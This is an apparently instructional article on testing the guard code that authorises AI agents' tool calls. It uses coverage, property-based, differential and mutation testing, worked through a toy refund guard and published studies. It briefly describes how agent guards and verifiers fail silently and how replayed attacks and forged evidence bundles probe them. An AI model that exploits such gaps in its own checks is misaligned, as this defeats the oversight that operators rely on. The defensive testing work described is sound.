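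Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 branch conditions from the model-dependent code to see which decisions the tests miss. Two people classified each condition independently and agreed almost perfectly. The tests exercised every outcome of 25.57% of the conditions, only some outcomes of 24.57%, and no outcomes of the remaining 49.86%.

The tests fully covered 15 of 30 policy guards, the highest rate among the four kinds of decision rule. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The category is also narrower than guard code as a whole. A comparison like `amount > LIMIT` might well count as a size or threshold check instead, and the tests fully covered only 18.69% of those.

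Xiong and colleagues suggest a reason for the better result that makes it less reassuring. Policies often sit behind a function of their own, so a test can replace that function with a mock, a stand-in that returns whatever answer the test needs. Suppose the shop's payment code asks the refund guard for a decision:

```python
def handle(tool, amount, customer, session_customer, decide=guard):
    if decide(tool, amount, customer, session_customer) == "deny":
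        return "refused"
    return "paid"

def test_denied():
    always_deny = lambda *args: "deny"
    assert handle("refund", 500, "ana", "ana", always_deny) == "refused"

def test_allowed():
    always_allow = lambda *args: "allow"
    assert handle("refund", 50, "ana", "ana", always_allow) == "paid"
```

The two tests take both branches of the `if` in `handle` and have proper assertions, but neither runs a line of the guard. The tests would still pass if someone deleted all three of the guard's checks, because the word "deny" comes from the test. They show that the payment code obeys a denial, but they give no evidence that the guard would issue one.

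All ten systems rely heavily on mocks to replace the language model, but mocking is not in itself the problem. Kimi Code's high scores are due in good part to how it mocks the model. Its developers wrote reusable helpers that produce realistic model responses, scripted interaction sequences and local stand-ins for outside services. A test built from these can send a proposed tool call through the real harness. OpenClaw's mocks are more ad hoc, and Xiong and colleagues think this makes its deeper code harder to reach. A guard test should therefore replace the model that proposes the action and keep the real code that checks it.

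### Generating the missing tests

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code that the existing tests don't execute. General test generators often fail on this code because they give the harness data it would never receive in practice, such as a tool call without a required field. HarnessTester gives the model written guidance on what each part of a harness requires from the others, and lets it look up the definitions of the objects it has to construct.

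Given two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41. These gains were 76% and 85% larger than those of the strongest competing tool for each system, and the gain in mutation score was 70% larger. Without the guidance and the lookup, the coverage gains fell by about half.

A harder trial used 250 past faults from the ten systems. The tests at the time could not expose any of these faults. Xiong and colleagues told each generator which function or class contained the fault, but not what was wrong or how the developers had repaired it. A fault counted as detected if a generated test failed on the faulty version, passed on the repaired one and survived a manual review. HarnessTester found 43 faults, its version without the special support found 15, and the best competing tools found 2.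 Seven more of HarnessTester's tests met the first two criteria but were wrong, usually because they checked for behaviour that the program was never required to have.

HarnessTester has a large lead over the other tools, but it still missed 83% of the faults even when given their locations. Writing a test that reaches a piece of code is evidently much easier than writing one that exposes a fault in it.

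Xiong and colleagues used HarnessTester's tests to find 122 faults in current versions of the software. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the study appeared. In one, an agent saved a secret value to a file because the code that should have removed it skipped nested lists. The test that exposed this fault read the saved file and asserted that the secret was absent. There was no repaired version to compare against, so people had to inspect every failing test. A team that uses such a generator on its own guard code will have to do the same.

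### Lines that no test runs

It takes empirical evidence to know whether tests with higher coverage find more real faults, but coverage alone shows which code is untested because no test runs it. Without Test 4, no test would run the line that refuses to pay the wrong customer, and a programmer could change its "deny" to "allow" without affecting any test result.

A team has to check coverage for the guard's own files, because a project-wide percentage can hide guard code that no test runs. OpenClaw's harness has more than 196,000 lines. A 200-line guard would be about 0.1% of that, so the overall figure would barely change if no test ever ran it. For each unexecuted line in the guard, the team can look for the matching row in its list of refusals. If the row exists, its test is missing or never reaches the line. If it doesn't, the team has to decide whether to extend the list or remove the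 code.

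## Writing property-based tests for a guard and judging their strength

A property-based test runs the refund guard on many calls that nobody chose in advance, whereas each of the guard's four tests checks only one call that its author thought of.

### From a rule to a failing call

In Hypothesis, the most popular Python library for this kind of testing, the shop's rule against refunding other customers can look like this:

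```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(amount=st.integers(1, 100), other=st.sampled_from(["ben", "cleo"]))
def test_other_customers(amount, other):
    assert guard("refund", amount, other, "ana") == "deny"
```

The `@given` line defines the generator. It draws a whole-number amount from 1 to 100 and a customer other than Ana, so every call breaks only the customer rule. The assertion is the property. Hypothesis runs the function many times with new values and reports any call that makes the assertion fail.

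For most software, the author of a property-based test doesn't know the right output for a random input. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026), a paper on testing a library for irregular arrays, gives the example of a sorting function, where the test can only assert that each element is no greater than the next. Guards are easier to test because the right answer to every forbidden call is "deny".

Suppose a faulty version of the guard compares the two customers only for refunds under 20. The first failing call might be a refund of 73 to Cleo. Hypothesis then shrinks the call by trying simpler values and keeping those that still fail, until it reaches a refund of 20 to Ben. No smaller amount fails, so the programmer knows to look for a condition that changes at 20. After the repair, the programmer adds the shrunken call to the ordinary tests so that it runs every time, whatever values the generator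 draws.

### Properties that suit a guard

Five properties apply to almost any guard. The refund guard has three of them.

| Property | Example for the refund guard | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The guard allows no forbidden action | It denies any refund to Ben in Ana's session | Yes |
| Adding a restriction never permits more | Any refund it allows with a limit of 50, it also allows with a limit of 100 | Yes |
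| Equivalent actions get the same verdict | It treats two refunds of 90 like one refund of 180 | No |
| Errors lead to denial | It denies a refund with a missing amount | No |
| The guard allows what the policy permits | It allows a first refund of 1 to 100 to Ana | Yes |

The last property is needed because a guard that always answers "deny" satisfies the other four. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026), a study of property-based tests for an air traffic control simulator, makes the more general point that code which does too little satisfies safety rules as easily as correct code does.

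*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) states the second property as a requirement that the tools an agent can see under a session's policy be a subset of those it could see without that policy. A test of this property sends the same random call to the guard under a strict setting and a looser one, and fails if only the strict setting allows the call. The tester doesn't need to know the correct verdict, which helps when a policy is too complicated to work out by hand. However, a guard that ignores its settings altogether also passes.

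That paper's design also handles errors as the fourth property requires. If the certificate describing what the user wants is missing, invalid or out of date, the system may only deny the call or ask for clarification.

Tests of equivalent actions also work by comparison. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of security rules for agent software, includes a property test that changes only the natural-language text around a request and checks that the authorization decision stays the same. For the refund guard, a more revealing test compares one refund of 180, which the guard denies, with two refunds of 90, which it allows. The test has to make more than one call to expose this difference.

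### Sequences of calls

A stateful test generates a series of actions and checks the rule after each one. For refunds within one session, a list of amounts is enough:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(1, 100), max_size=5))
def test_session_total(amounts):
    paid = 0
    for amount in amounts:
        if guard("refund", amount, "ana", "ana") == "allow":
            paid += amount
        assert paid <= 100
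```

Suppose the generator draws two refunds of 90. The guard allows both, so `paid` rises to 90 and then to 180, and the assertion fails. Shrinking can reduce the pair to two refunds that only just break the rule, such as 1 and 100.

A test that makes two calls with random amounts exposes this fault about half the time, because 5,050 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of amounts from 1 to 100 add up to more than 100. Single calls from the same generator would never expose it, because the policy permits each of them on its own.

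Once the guard keeps a record of earlier refunds, the test must open a new session at the start of each run, or refunds from one run will count against the next.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* mentions two agent toolkits that already include budget rules of this kind, one of which can total a user's spending over a session or a day. Testing other rules requires other kinds of steps in the sequence. According to *LEANGUARD*, a verdict can also depend on what the user has been shown, whether someone authorised the action earlier and whether the agent has already attempted it. A fuller test of the refund guard would therefore mix refunds with retries, changes of customer and restarts of the program.

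Random sequences may miss a rare order of events. *HoldSpec* (2026) instead derives its tests systematically from a model of the states a payment hold can be in, where a hold is a sum that a merchant reserves on a card before charging it. The tests visit every state they can reach from outside, and in each one they make every call that the payment provider must refuse according to the model. A refused call leaves the state unchanged, so a test can make these calls one after another without a reset. By contrast, if a guard locks an account after several refusals, each check would need a fresh start.

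### Comparing the guard with a reference model

The variable `paid` in the stateful test is a second, very small implementation of the shop's limit. Differential testing extends this idea to the whole policy. The tester writes a second, simple version of the guard, sends the same random inputs to both versions and investigates every disagreement.

The best-documented example is Cedar, Amazon's language for writing authorization policies. An application sends a request to Cedar's engine, which allows or denies it according to the policies. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the main components. The production version is written in the programming language Rust. The other is a model written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model is 1,673 lines, about a tenth as long as the production version. The team proved several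 properties of the model, including that a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it, and that Cedar denies a request if no policy permits it.

Those proofs don't cover the Rust code, so the team compares the two versions every day on random policies, data and requests. Each test target runs for six hours, and most targets get through millions of inputs in that time. For code without a model, such as the policy parser, the team tests ordinary properties. One is that printing a policy and parsing the result gives the same policy.

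Random testing found 21 bugs, ten through comparison with the model and eleven through other properties. Work on the proofs found four more. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the model, which rejected the valid internet address `::`, for example. In another case, the two versions measured text length in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users. Tests of how several policies combine into one verdict found no bugs.

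Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generators never or rarely produced, three involved malformed input that the generators did not systematically produce, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the first three was a mistake in the operator that checks whether a user or resource belongs to a group. This bug is the most worrying of the nine for a guard, because group membership often decides the verdict.

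A reference model can be much smaller than Cedar's. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes a 148-line reference model for a program that governs what AI agents may do. The model runs only in tests, which check seven properties on 10,000 random inputs each. One of these properties is that a higher trust level never reduces an agent's permissions.

Like the list of refusals, the model should come from the policy, not the guard. If the model also limited each refund separately, both the model and the guard would allow the second refund of 90, and comparing them would show no difference.

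### What the generator can reach

If the limit check uses `>=` instead of `>`, the guard is wrong only at 100. Only the last property in the table can expose this error, and only if the generator produces 100.

A generator that draws whole amounts uniformly from 0 to 10,000 does so once in 10,001 runs on average. Its chance of finding the fault in 100 runs is

1 − (10,000 ÷ 10,001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

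A generator that picks the limit itself one time in ten has a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997, or 99.997%.

The first generator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance, and the second needs 29. Hypothesis favours edge cases and doesn't draw uniformly, so its odds would differ. But the tester knows which amount the policy singles out and can put it in the generator.

Drawing amounts from too wide a range also weakens the test of the customer rule. If `test_other_customers` drew amounts from 0 to 10,000, the limit would deny 99% of its calls whether or not the customer check worked. If someone deleted the customer check, 100 runs with uniformly drawn amounts would reveal the deletion only about 64% of the time, whereas with amounts from 1 to 100 the first run would reveal it.

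Cedar's developers had a larger version of this problem. Inputs from one of their generators executed every line of the code under test, yet 35.5% of the conditions in the generated policies were just "true" or "false" and tested nothing interesting. Adding another generator reduced the share to 9.7%.

Good generators can take a lot of work. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, report that Cedar's hand-written generator took about six months to reach a working draft of 5,400 lines, and that the team changed it in 39 of the next 41 months. They built a replacement using a program that derives generators from a formal description of valid policies, which a language model had helped to translate. They also proved facts about the new generators' output. For example, at least 27% of the generated schemas (descriptions of an application's users, actions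 and resources) contain more than one valid combination of user type, action and resource type, as long as the settings allow it. With such a proof, nobody has to run the generator for days to find out whether it ever produces a rare but important case. The refund guard doesn't need any of this because its whole generator fits on one line.

Some generators produce inputs freely and discard those that don't meet a property's preconditions. *PROGRESS* (Mo, Ulfat and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 150 properties of Java programs with preconditions that are hard to meet. An ordinary property-based testing tool met all the preconditions for only 18 properties, so it never checked the other 132. PROGRESS gives each input a score that improves with every precondition it meets, then searches for inputs with better scores. It met all the preconditions for 70 properties.

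What can a team conclude when every run passes? If the guard gives a wrong answer on a fraction *p* of the generator's inputs, *n* independent runs will all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If all *n* runs pass, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A hundred passing runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 3%, and 10,000 rule out rates above about 0.03%. Runs that the test discarded don't count towards *n*. The formula also doesn't strictly apply to tools that choose inputs based on earlier runs, such as the one behind Cedar's tests.

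The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the way the generator draws them. In the earlier example of the guard with `>=` and the uniform generator, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 runs all miss the amount 100, and the team would then report a failure rate below 0.03%. But if 5% of real refund requests were for exactly 100, the guard would wrongly block all of those. The bound is even less informative about an agent that is looking for gaps.

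Planted faults give a more direct way to compare generators. Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a platform for this in *Etna*. They chose planted faults over coverage because higher coverage doesn't always lead to finding more bugs. They pair each fault with a property it breaks and usually run each generator ten times, for up to 60 seconds each time. A generator gets credit only for faults it finds in all ten trials.

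In one example from Keles and colleagues, generators that use only the data's type can find every planted fault in a simple search tree, even though they have to discard invalid trees. They do less well on red-black trees, whose stricter rules random data seldom satisfies. A team could run the same comparison on a guard with the faults described above: the `>=`, the deleted customer check and the missing session total.

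### Property tests and ordinary tests compared

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and sorted their property-based tests into 12 kinds. They planted faults in 40 projects and recorded which tests caught them. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many faults as the average unit test, which checks a few examples chosen by hand.

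The totals, however, favour unit tests. In Canedo's summary, the tests caught 1,610 planted faults altogether. Unit tests caught 1,365 of these and property-based tests caught 467. Unit tests caught more in 32 of the 40 projects, property-based tests caught more in 6, and 2 were ties. The two results are compatible because projects have far more unit tests, perhaps 150 for every property-based one if the averages applied evenly. The totals also imply that about 245 faults, or 15%, were caught only by property-based tests, so a guard should have both kinds.

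The most effective kinds of property-based test looked for exceptions or checked that a value belonged to a collection or had the right type. These caught over 19 times as many faults as other kinds. That ranking is a poor guide for testing a guard, because planted faults often crash a program or produce a value of the wrong type, which these tests catch. A guard that wrongly answers "allow" returns a valid verdict of the right type without crashing, so these tests would miss it.

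Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of random inputs. Of the faults that property-based tests caught, 76% were caught within the first 20 inputs and, by Canedo's account, 96% within 350. Running the same test for longer therefore usually adds little. Catching the remaining faults probably requires a different generator or assertion.

### Expected answers that move with the fault

Canedo found that a property-based test can miss a fault, whatever inputs it generates, if its assertion calculates the expected value using the code under test. In the study's simulator, aircraft fly oval holding patterns whose width depends on their speed. One test compared that width with a value calculated from the simulator's own function and speed. A planted fault lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% narrower. The expected width shrank by the same amount, so the test passed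 even though it tolerated an error of only 6%.

The same mistake is easy to make when testing a guard. Here are two ways to test the refund limit:

```python
assert guard("refund", LIMIT + 1, "ana", "ana") == "deny"
assert guard("refund", 101, "ana", "ana") == "deny"
```

If someone raises `LIMIT` to 1,000, the first line still passes, because it tests a refund of 1,001 and the guard denies it. The second line correctly fails, because its number comes from the policy. A generator that draws amounts "from 1 to `LIMIT`" has the same flaw as the first line. Checked coverage would not reveal the problem, because the guard's code influences the asserted result in both lines.

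Canedo planted 366 faults in four modules of the simulator. The property-based tests caught only 3 that the hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests caught 64 that the property-based tests missed. Canedo then rewrote the holding-pattern test to use published flight procedures, and it caught 8 more of that module's 46 faults. A sound test elsewhere lost 4 of 19 detections when Canedo made the opposite change. These numbers come from one person's study of one system, so they don't show how common the weakness is. The two experiments do show that it makes tests miss faults, since each changed only the source of the expected values and Canedo had predicted the results.

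Tools that generate regression tests make this mistake by design. They run the current program, record what it does and assert that it will do the same next time. On the refund guard, such a tool might try two refunds of 90 and write a test asserting that the guard allows both. Mo and colleagues planted 562 faults in 25 Java systems and found that tests generated this way caught none of them. PROGRESS, which has a language model derive properties from documentation and the surrounding code, caught 328 (58%). The zero was almost inevitable, so the 42% that PROGRESS missed is more informative.

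### Properties written by language models

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write properties from documentation alone. It uses 365 faults planted in 40 Python libraries, chosen so that generic random inputs almost never trigger them and the libraries' own tests miss them. Of these, 94 appear only across several calls or functions, like the refund guard's missing total. A fault counts as found if at least one test fails when the fault is present and passes when it is removed.

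When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults, with Claude Opus 4.8 finding 81.2%. When asked only for a test that exposes a bug, it tended to stop after the first bug. Nearly all of its improvement came from being told to use Hypothesis and to test the whole documented specification. For a guard, that means asking the model to write a property for every row in the list of refusals. Eight of the nine models came out between November 2025 and April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

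Benchmarks like this one count missed faults but not false alarms. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, measured false alarms by running an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent inferred properties from code and documentation, ran the tests and wrote 984 bug reports. After discarding the fifth of the reports that a model had scored lowest, two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At the 56% rate, each valid bug cost about $10 in model use. The researchers submitted five bugs to the packages' developers, who had merged three of the proposed fixes by publication.

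Many disagreements were about what the software was supposed to do. For example, the agent assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. It doesn't when it uses the older Julian calendar, and the developers replied that this was intended. Maaz and colleagues also disagreed among themselves fairly often before agreeing on a verdict for each report. A guard's written policy should settle most such questions, so the agent should quote the policy sentence behind each property it writes. A reviewer can then check the property against that sentence before anyone changes the guard.

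## Running mutation analysis on a guard

Mutation analysis can measure all of a guard's tests together, whether people or programs wrote them.

### The procedure

1. Run all the tests on the unchanged guard. Every test has to pass, because a test that already fails will also fail on every mutant and appear to kill them all.
2. Generate the mutants. A mutation operator is a rule for changing code, such as "delete a statement" or "replace `>` with `>=`". The tool applies each operator wherever it fits, at one place per mutant.
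3. Run the tests on each mutant. A mutant survives if every test still passes.
4. Look for equivalent mutants among the survivors and remove them from the count.
5. Compute the score with the formula below.
6. Read the remaining survivors, work out why no test failed on each, and repair the tests.

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Mutation tools calculate scores differently. Stryker, the tool that Canedo used on the air traffic simulator, counts a mutant that runs for too long as killed and includes mutants that no test executes in the total. The property-based tests for the holding-pattern module scored 26.09% this way. Leaving out the unexecuted mutants would have raised the score to 41.38% without any change to the tests. The stricter count is better for a guard because mutants in a refusal that no test runs then lower the score.

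It also helps to record how each test failed, because a mutant that crashes can make a test fail even if the test asserts nothing. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) removed five protections, one at a time, from a program that checks an agent's tool calls and passes them on to outside services, and they separated failed assertions from unexpected errors. Assertions caught all five removals, with between 2 and 15 of the 43 tests failing each time. But Waghmare and Sufi picked the five themselves, and the loss of a whole protection is fairly easy to catch.

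### Four mutants of the refund guard

A short script can carry out the first three steps for one operator, the deletion of a refusal:

```python
import pathlib, subprocess, sys

path = pathlib.Path("guard.py")
original = path.read_text()
parts = original.split('return "deny"')

def run_tests():
    return subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-B", "-m", "pytest"]).returncode

assert run_tests() == 0      # every test passes on the original
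assert len(parts) == 4       # the guard has three refusals, as expected

try:
    for i in range(1, 4):
        before = 'return "deny"'.join(parts[:i])
        after = 'return "deny"'.join(parts[i:])
        path.write_text(before + "pass" + after)
        print(i, {0: "survived", 1: "killed"}.get(run_tests(), "error"))
finally:
    path.write_text(original)
```

The script replaces one `return "deny"` at a time with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. It reports a kill only if pytest, the program that runs the tests, exits with code 1, which means the tests ran and at least one failed. Any other nonzero code means something else went wrong. The `-B` option stops Python from saving compiled code. Without it, Python could reuse one mutant's compiled code for the next, because the three mutants are equally long and the script writes them in quick succession.

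A fourth mutant, made by hand, changes the limit from "above 100" to "100 or above". The four original tests give these results:

| Mutant | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool refusal deleted | Killed by Test 2 | The guard allows the store credit |
| Limit refusal deleted | Survives | The customer check denies the call in Test 3 |
| Customer refusal deleted | Survives | Test 4 gets "allow" but asserts nothing |
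| `>` changed to `>=` | Survives | No test proposes exactly 100 |

The score is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, for tests that reach 100% line coverage and 100% branch coverage.

Each surviving mutant goes undetected because a different step between faulty code and a failed test doesn't happen. When the limit refusal is removed, Test 3 runs the faulty code and the guard wrongly continues to the customer check. That check denies the refund because it is for Ben, so the error doesn't reach the output. When the customer refusal is removed, Test 4 produces a wrong output, "allow", but no assertion checks it. The `>=` mutant doesn't produce a wrong state in any test, because the tested values, 20, 50 and 500, give the same result under both comparisons.

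The repairs follow directly. Test 3 needs a call that breaks only the limit, Test 4 needs an assertion, and the boundary needs a test of its own:

```python
def test_3():
    assert guard("refund", 101, "ana", "ana") == "deny"

def test_4():
    assert guard("refund", 20, "ben", "ana") == "deny"

def test_5():
    assert guard("refund", 100, "ana", "ana") == "allow"
```

All five tests pass on the original guard, and together they kill all four mutants, for a score of 4 ÷ 4, or 1.00. The unchanged guard still allows two refunds of 60 to Ana. The score doesn't reflect this flaw because no mutant can represent a missing check.

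The test of the session total would expose this fault, but it can't be included in the mutation run yet because it fails on the unchanged guard. Without the first assertion in the script, adding this test to the four original ones would kill every mutant and raise their score from 0.25 to a false 1.00. The programmer first has to write the missing check, which gives the guard a fourth refusal. The test can then show that this refusal works.

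The team can also include property-based tests, but should fix the generator's random seed. Otherwise a test may kill a mutant in one run and miss it in the next.

### Equivalent and duplicate mutants

None of the four mutants is equivalent to the original, but a fifth that changes `amount > 100` to `amount >= 101` might be. If the shop refunds only whole amounts, the two conditions always agree and no test can kill the mutant. If it also refunds fractions, the original denies 100.50 and the mutant allows it, so tests that don't kill the mutant have a gap. The tester can't tell which case applies from the guard's code alone and needs to know which amounts the payment program accepts. *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, an article by the software security company Trail of Bits, gives a similar example in which changing `x > 0` to `x != 0` has no effect if `x` can't be negative.

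No program can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent. At 39%, perfect tests would score only 0.61 if nobody removed the equivalent mutants. People usually have to make the final decision, which is practical for a guard because the code is small.

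A team must use the specification, not the test results, to decide whether a mutant is equivalent. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about limits on what an agent may spend and checks that its work is complete, notes that competent studies do this. If a team calls mutants equivalent because no test fails on them, it removes the tests' misses from the denominator, and every score becomes perfect.

Some automatic filters come close to this mistake. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (Alimadadi and Gharachorlu, 2026) presents a tool that discards a mutant if it changes neither the program's execution nor its state. This saves a lot of reading. But if the filter relied only on the four original tests of the refund guard, it would discard the `>=` mutant, a real fault that those tests can't activate.

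Duplicate mutants distort the score in the opposite direction. *Search-Based Generation of Undetected Quantum Circuit Mutants* (2026) explains that a test which kills one mutant also kills all its duplicates, so a large group of them can raise the score even if the tests haven't improved. Suppose a tool made ten more mutants of the refund guard, each disabling the tool check in a slightly different way. Test 2 would kill all ten, and the original tests would score 11 ÷ 14, or 0.79, even though they would still have the same three gaps.

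The survivors are therefore more informative than the score. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes programs that check the answers of untrusted solvers and carry machine-checked proofs of their own correctness, so a mutant was caught when a proof failed, rather than a test. An AI agent sorted 102 mutants by cause, 96 of them survivors and six written by hand. Only ten were equivalent. Another 32 rejected more than the original did, which the specifications allowed because they prohibited only wrong acceptances. Eleven changed the code that outputs the verdict, which the proofs did not cover, and this finding led to a proof for that code too.

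Only tests of permitted actions can kill the 32 mutants that rejected too much, as with the `>=` mutant of the refund guard.

### Checks that hide each other

When another check hides a deletion, the tests may be using the wrong input, as Test 3 did. In a larger example, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* removed 16 mechanisms, one at a time, from a program that authorises agents' tool calls, and replayed the same 18 attacks on every copy. Seven of the removals let no additional attack through. For six of these, a separate test that left every other condition valid showed that the removed check mattered. The seventh mechanism only kept audit records, so removing it couldn't let an attack through.

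Removing the approval step also broke the set-up of three attacks. The benchmark correctly recorded these as inconclusive, because an attack that never took place provides no evidence about the guard.

It isn't always obvious whether a surviving mutant needs a new test input or could be caught by a new assertion. To find out, Xu and Tao replayed each test input step by step on the original and the mutant, and recorded where the two first differed. One of their survivors ignored capitalization when it compared session names, and no test used two names that differed only in capitalization. The internal state therefore never differed, so no assertion could have caught the mutant with the existing inputs. Where the state does differ, an assertion about it can work as well as a new input. Before writing the new tests, Xu and Tao wrote down which input should kill each of their five survivors,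 and all five predictions were correct.

Sometimes a guard has two checks for the same thing. OntoCode's *Mutation testing baseline (path_jail + OWL patch)* (2026) reports results for code that keeps file access inside a workspace. The tests caught 24 of 35 mutants at first, and 31 after the developers strengthened the tests. One of the four surviving mutants deletes a case that a neighbouring check also covers.

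Repairing the refund guard would create the same situation. Once the guard adds up the refunds in a session, a single refund of 101 also breaks the limit on the total. As long as the guard also refuses negative amounts, deleting the old single-refund check changes no verdict, so the mutant is equivalent. The shop could remove the old check. If it keeps both as a precaution, the guard can return the reason for each denial, and a test can assert that the reason for denying 101 is the single-refund limit. The mutant would give a different reason, so the test would kill it.

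### Why delete refusals

Deleting a refusal imitates a check that someone forgot to write or removed by accident. Another operator changes "deny" to "allow", which makes a mutant that is easier to catch. If the limit check in the refund guard returns "allow", the guard never reaches the customer check, and the original Test 3 fails. The original tests kill two of the three mutants made this way, but only one of the three made by deletion. To kill a deletion mutant, a test needs a request that breaks the deleted rule and no other.

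*Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) cites experiments in which deleting statements produced few equivalent mutants and gave a good balance between the number of mutants and the strength of the tests that kill them.

Researchers tried deletion on rejection code before anyone applied it to agents. Many programs reject bad input by throwing an exception, an error signal that interrupts normal execution. In *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021) deleted these throw statements one at a time in 27 long-established Java libraries with good general test coverage. They also applied six other mutation operators for exception code. The tests killed 68% of the 12,331 mutants. For deleted throw statements alone, the share killed ranged from 22% to 100% across libraries, with a median of 74%, so the tests typically missed about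 a quarter of the deletions.

### One verifier, every refusal

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind for AI agents. Hill wrote a verifier for claims about AI agents. It reads a bundle of evidence files and declared results, recomputes the results from the evidence, and either accepts the bundle or lists reasons for refusing it. Like a guard, the verifier consists mainly of checks that can lead to a refusal, and people rely on its verdict, but it doesn't stop an agent's actions.

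Each refusal is a statement that adds a reason to the list. Hill's script replaced these statements one at a time with `pass`. It counted a replacement as caught if a unit test failed, if the verifier stopped accepting a valid example, or if the verifier stopped refusing at least one of the bundles that Hill had tampered with.

| Stage | Refusals deleted | Caught | Score | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
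| First measurement | 112 | 37 | 0.330 | 114 |
| After repairs to four known holes | 119 | 39 | 0.328 | 114 |
| After one test for each original survivor | 119 | 112 | 0.941 | 189 |
| Later version | 143 | 143 | 1.000 | 258 |

At first, deleting any one of 75 refusals, two thirds of the total, caused no test to fail. Only two of the 27 Java libraries that Lima and colleagues studied had tests that caught a smaller share of deleted throw statements. An outside engineer had already audited the verifier, and Hill had adopted the engineer's fix for the audit's main finding.

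Hill had found four more holes by hand. Repairing them took seven new refusals, and Hill added a tampered example for each hole. The score barely changed, because the tests and examples caught the deletion of only two of the seven new refusals and the same 37 of the original 112 as before. The repairs closed the four holes but gave no information about any other refusal. This is probably the most useful result for a team that has just fixed the problems found in an audit.

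The third row shows the results after Hill added 75 tests, one for each surviving mutant. Each test asserts the exact list of reasons the verifier should give. For most of the survivors, deleting the refusal made the verifier accept the bad bundle, because no other check rejected it.

The score later fell from 1.000 to 0.972 when Hill added twelve refusals and the tests caught the deletion of only eight of them. The existing tests still worked, but new refusals had been added without tests, as had happened after the four repairs. Hill now reruns the measurement automatically and rejects any version whose score is too low.

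The tampered examples did worst. The first measurement had 16 of them, meant to prove that the verifier could refuse a bad bundle. Without the unit tests, they caught 10 of the 112 deletions. They could have caught at most 16, however well Hill had written them, because each example can catch only one deletion unless the test also checks the reasons for refusal. Deleting a refusal makes the verifier accept a bundle only if the bundle triggers no other refusal. The same limit applies to a collection of blocked attacks used as evidence about a guard.

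### Scores that are too good

The first run after the four repairs reported that the tests had caught 119 of 119 deletions, but the true figure was 39. One of the new rules correctly rejected two real bundles that two old tests still required the verifier to accept. Those tests failed on the unchanged verifier and on every mutant, so the script counted every mutant as caught. PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, does not start if tests fail on the unchanged code, and Hill's script now works the same way.

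An earlier check reported that the verifier had refused all 16 tampered bundles, but the verifier had never started. The check treated every nonzero exit code as a refusal. Hill counted seven such failures in measuring tools during the study, four of them in tools built to detect checks that pass without examining anything.

A harmless-looking change to the code can also distort the score. Hill moved four refusals into one shared helper function. The test results didn't change, but the number of refusals counted fell from 143 to 140. Deleting the shared statement disables all four refusals at once, so a test of any one of them catches the deletion, and removing the tests for the other three wouldn't affect the score.

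The refund guard shows how large the effect can be. A programmer could combine its three checks into one:

```python
    if (tool not in ALLOWED_TOOLS or amount > LIMIT
            or customer != session_customer):
        return "deny"
```

The guard behaves as before, but it now has a single refusal. Test 2 catches the deletion of that refusal, so the four original tests now score 1 ÷ 1 instead of 1 ÷ 3. One remedy is to record the expected number of refusals and stop if it changes, as Hill's script now does and the second assertion in the script above does. Another is to use an operator from Alimadadi and Gharachorlu that removes one part of a combined condition at a time. It produces three mutants here, and the original tests again kill only one.

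Even a correctly measured score of 1.000 covers only the refusals already in the code. Three of the four holes Hill found by hand corresponded to refusals that had been deleted without any test failing, so the measurement would have revealed them. The fourth was an omission fault: no rule required a check to read every piece of evidence, so there was no refusal to delete. While Hill was writing up the study, the outside engineer reported another bundle that the verifier wrongly accepted when its score was 1.000.

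Hill's script searches only for statements that add to the list of reasons, so it also skips six places where the verifier rejects a bundle by returning early or raising an exception. If a guard can refuse in several ways, the script needs a search pattern for each.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that its validation step also rejected all 24 faulty versions of an authorization profile, which describes the routes by which an agent's actions take effect. The same limit applies because, as the paper notes, this result doesn't show that the profile lists every route in a real installation.

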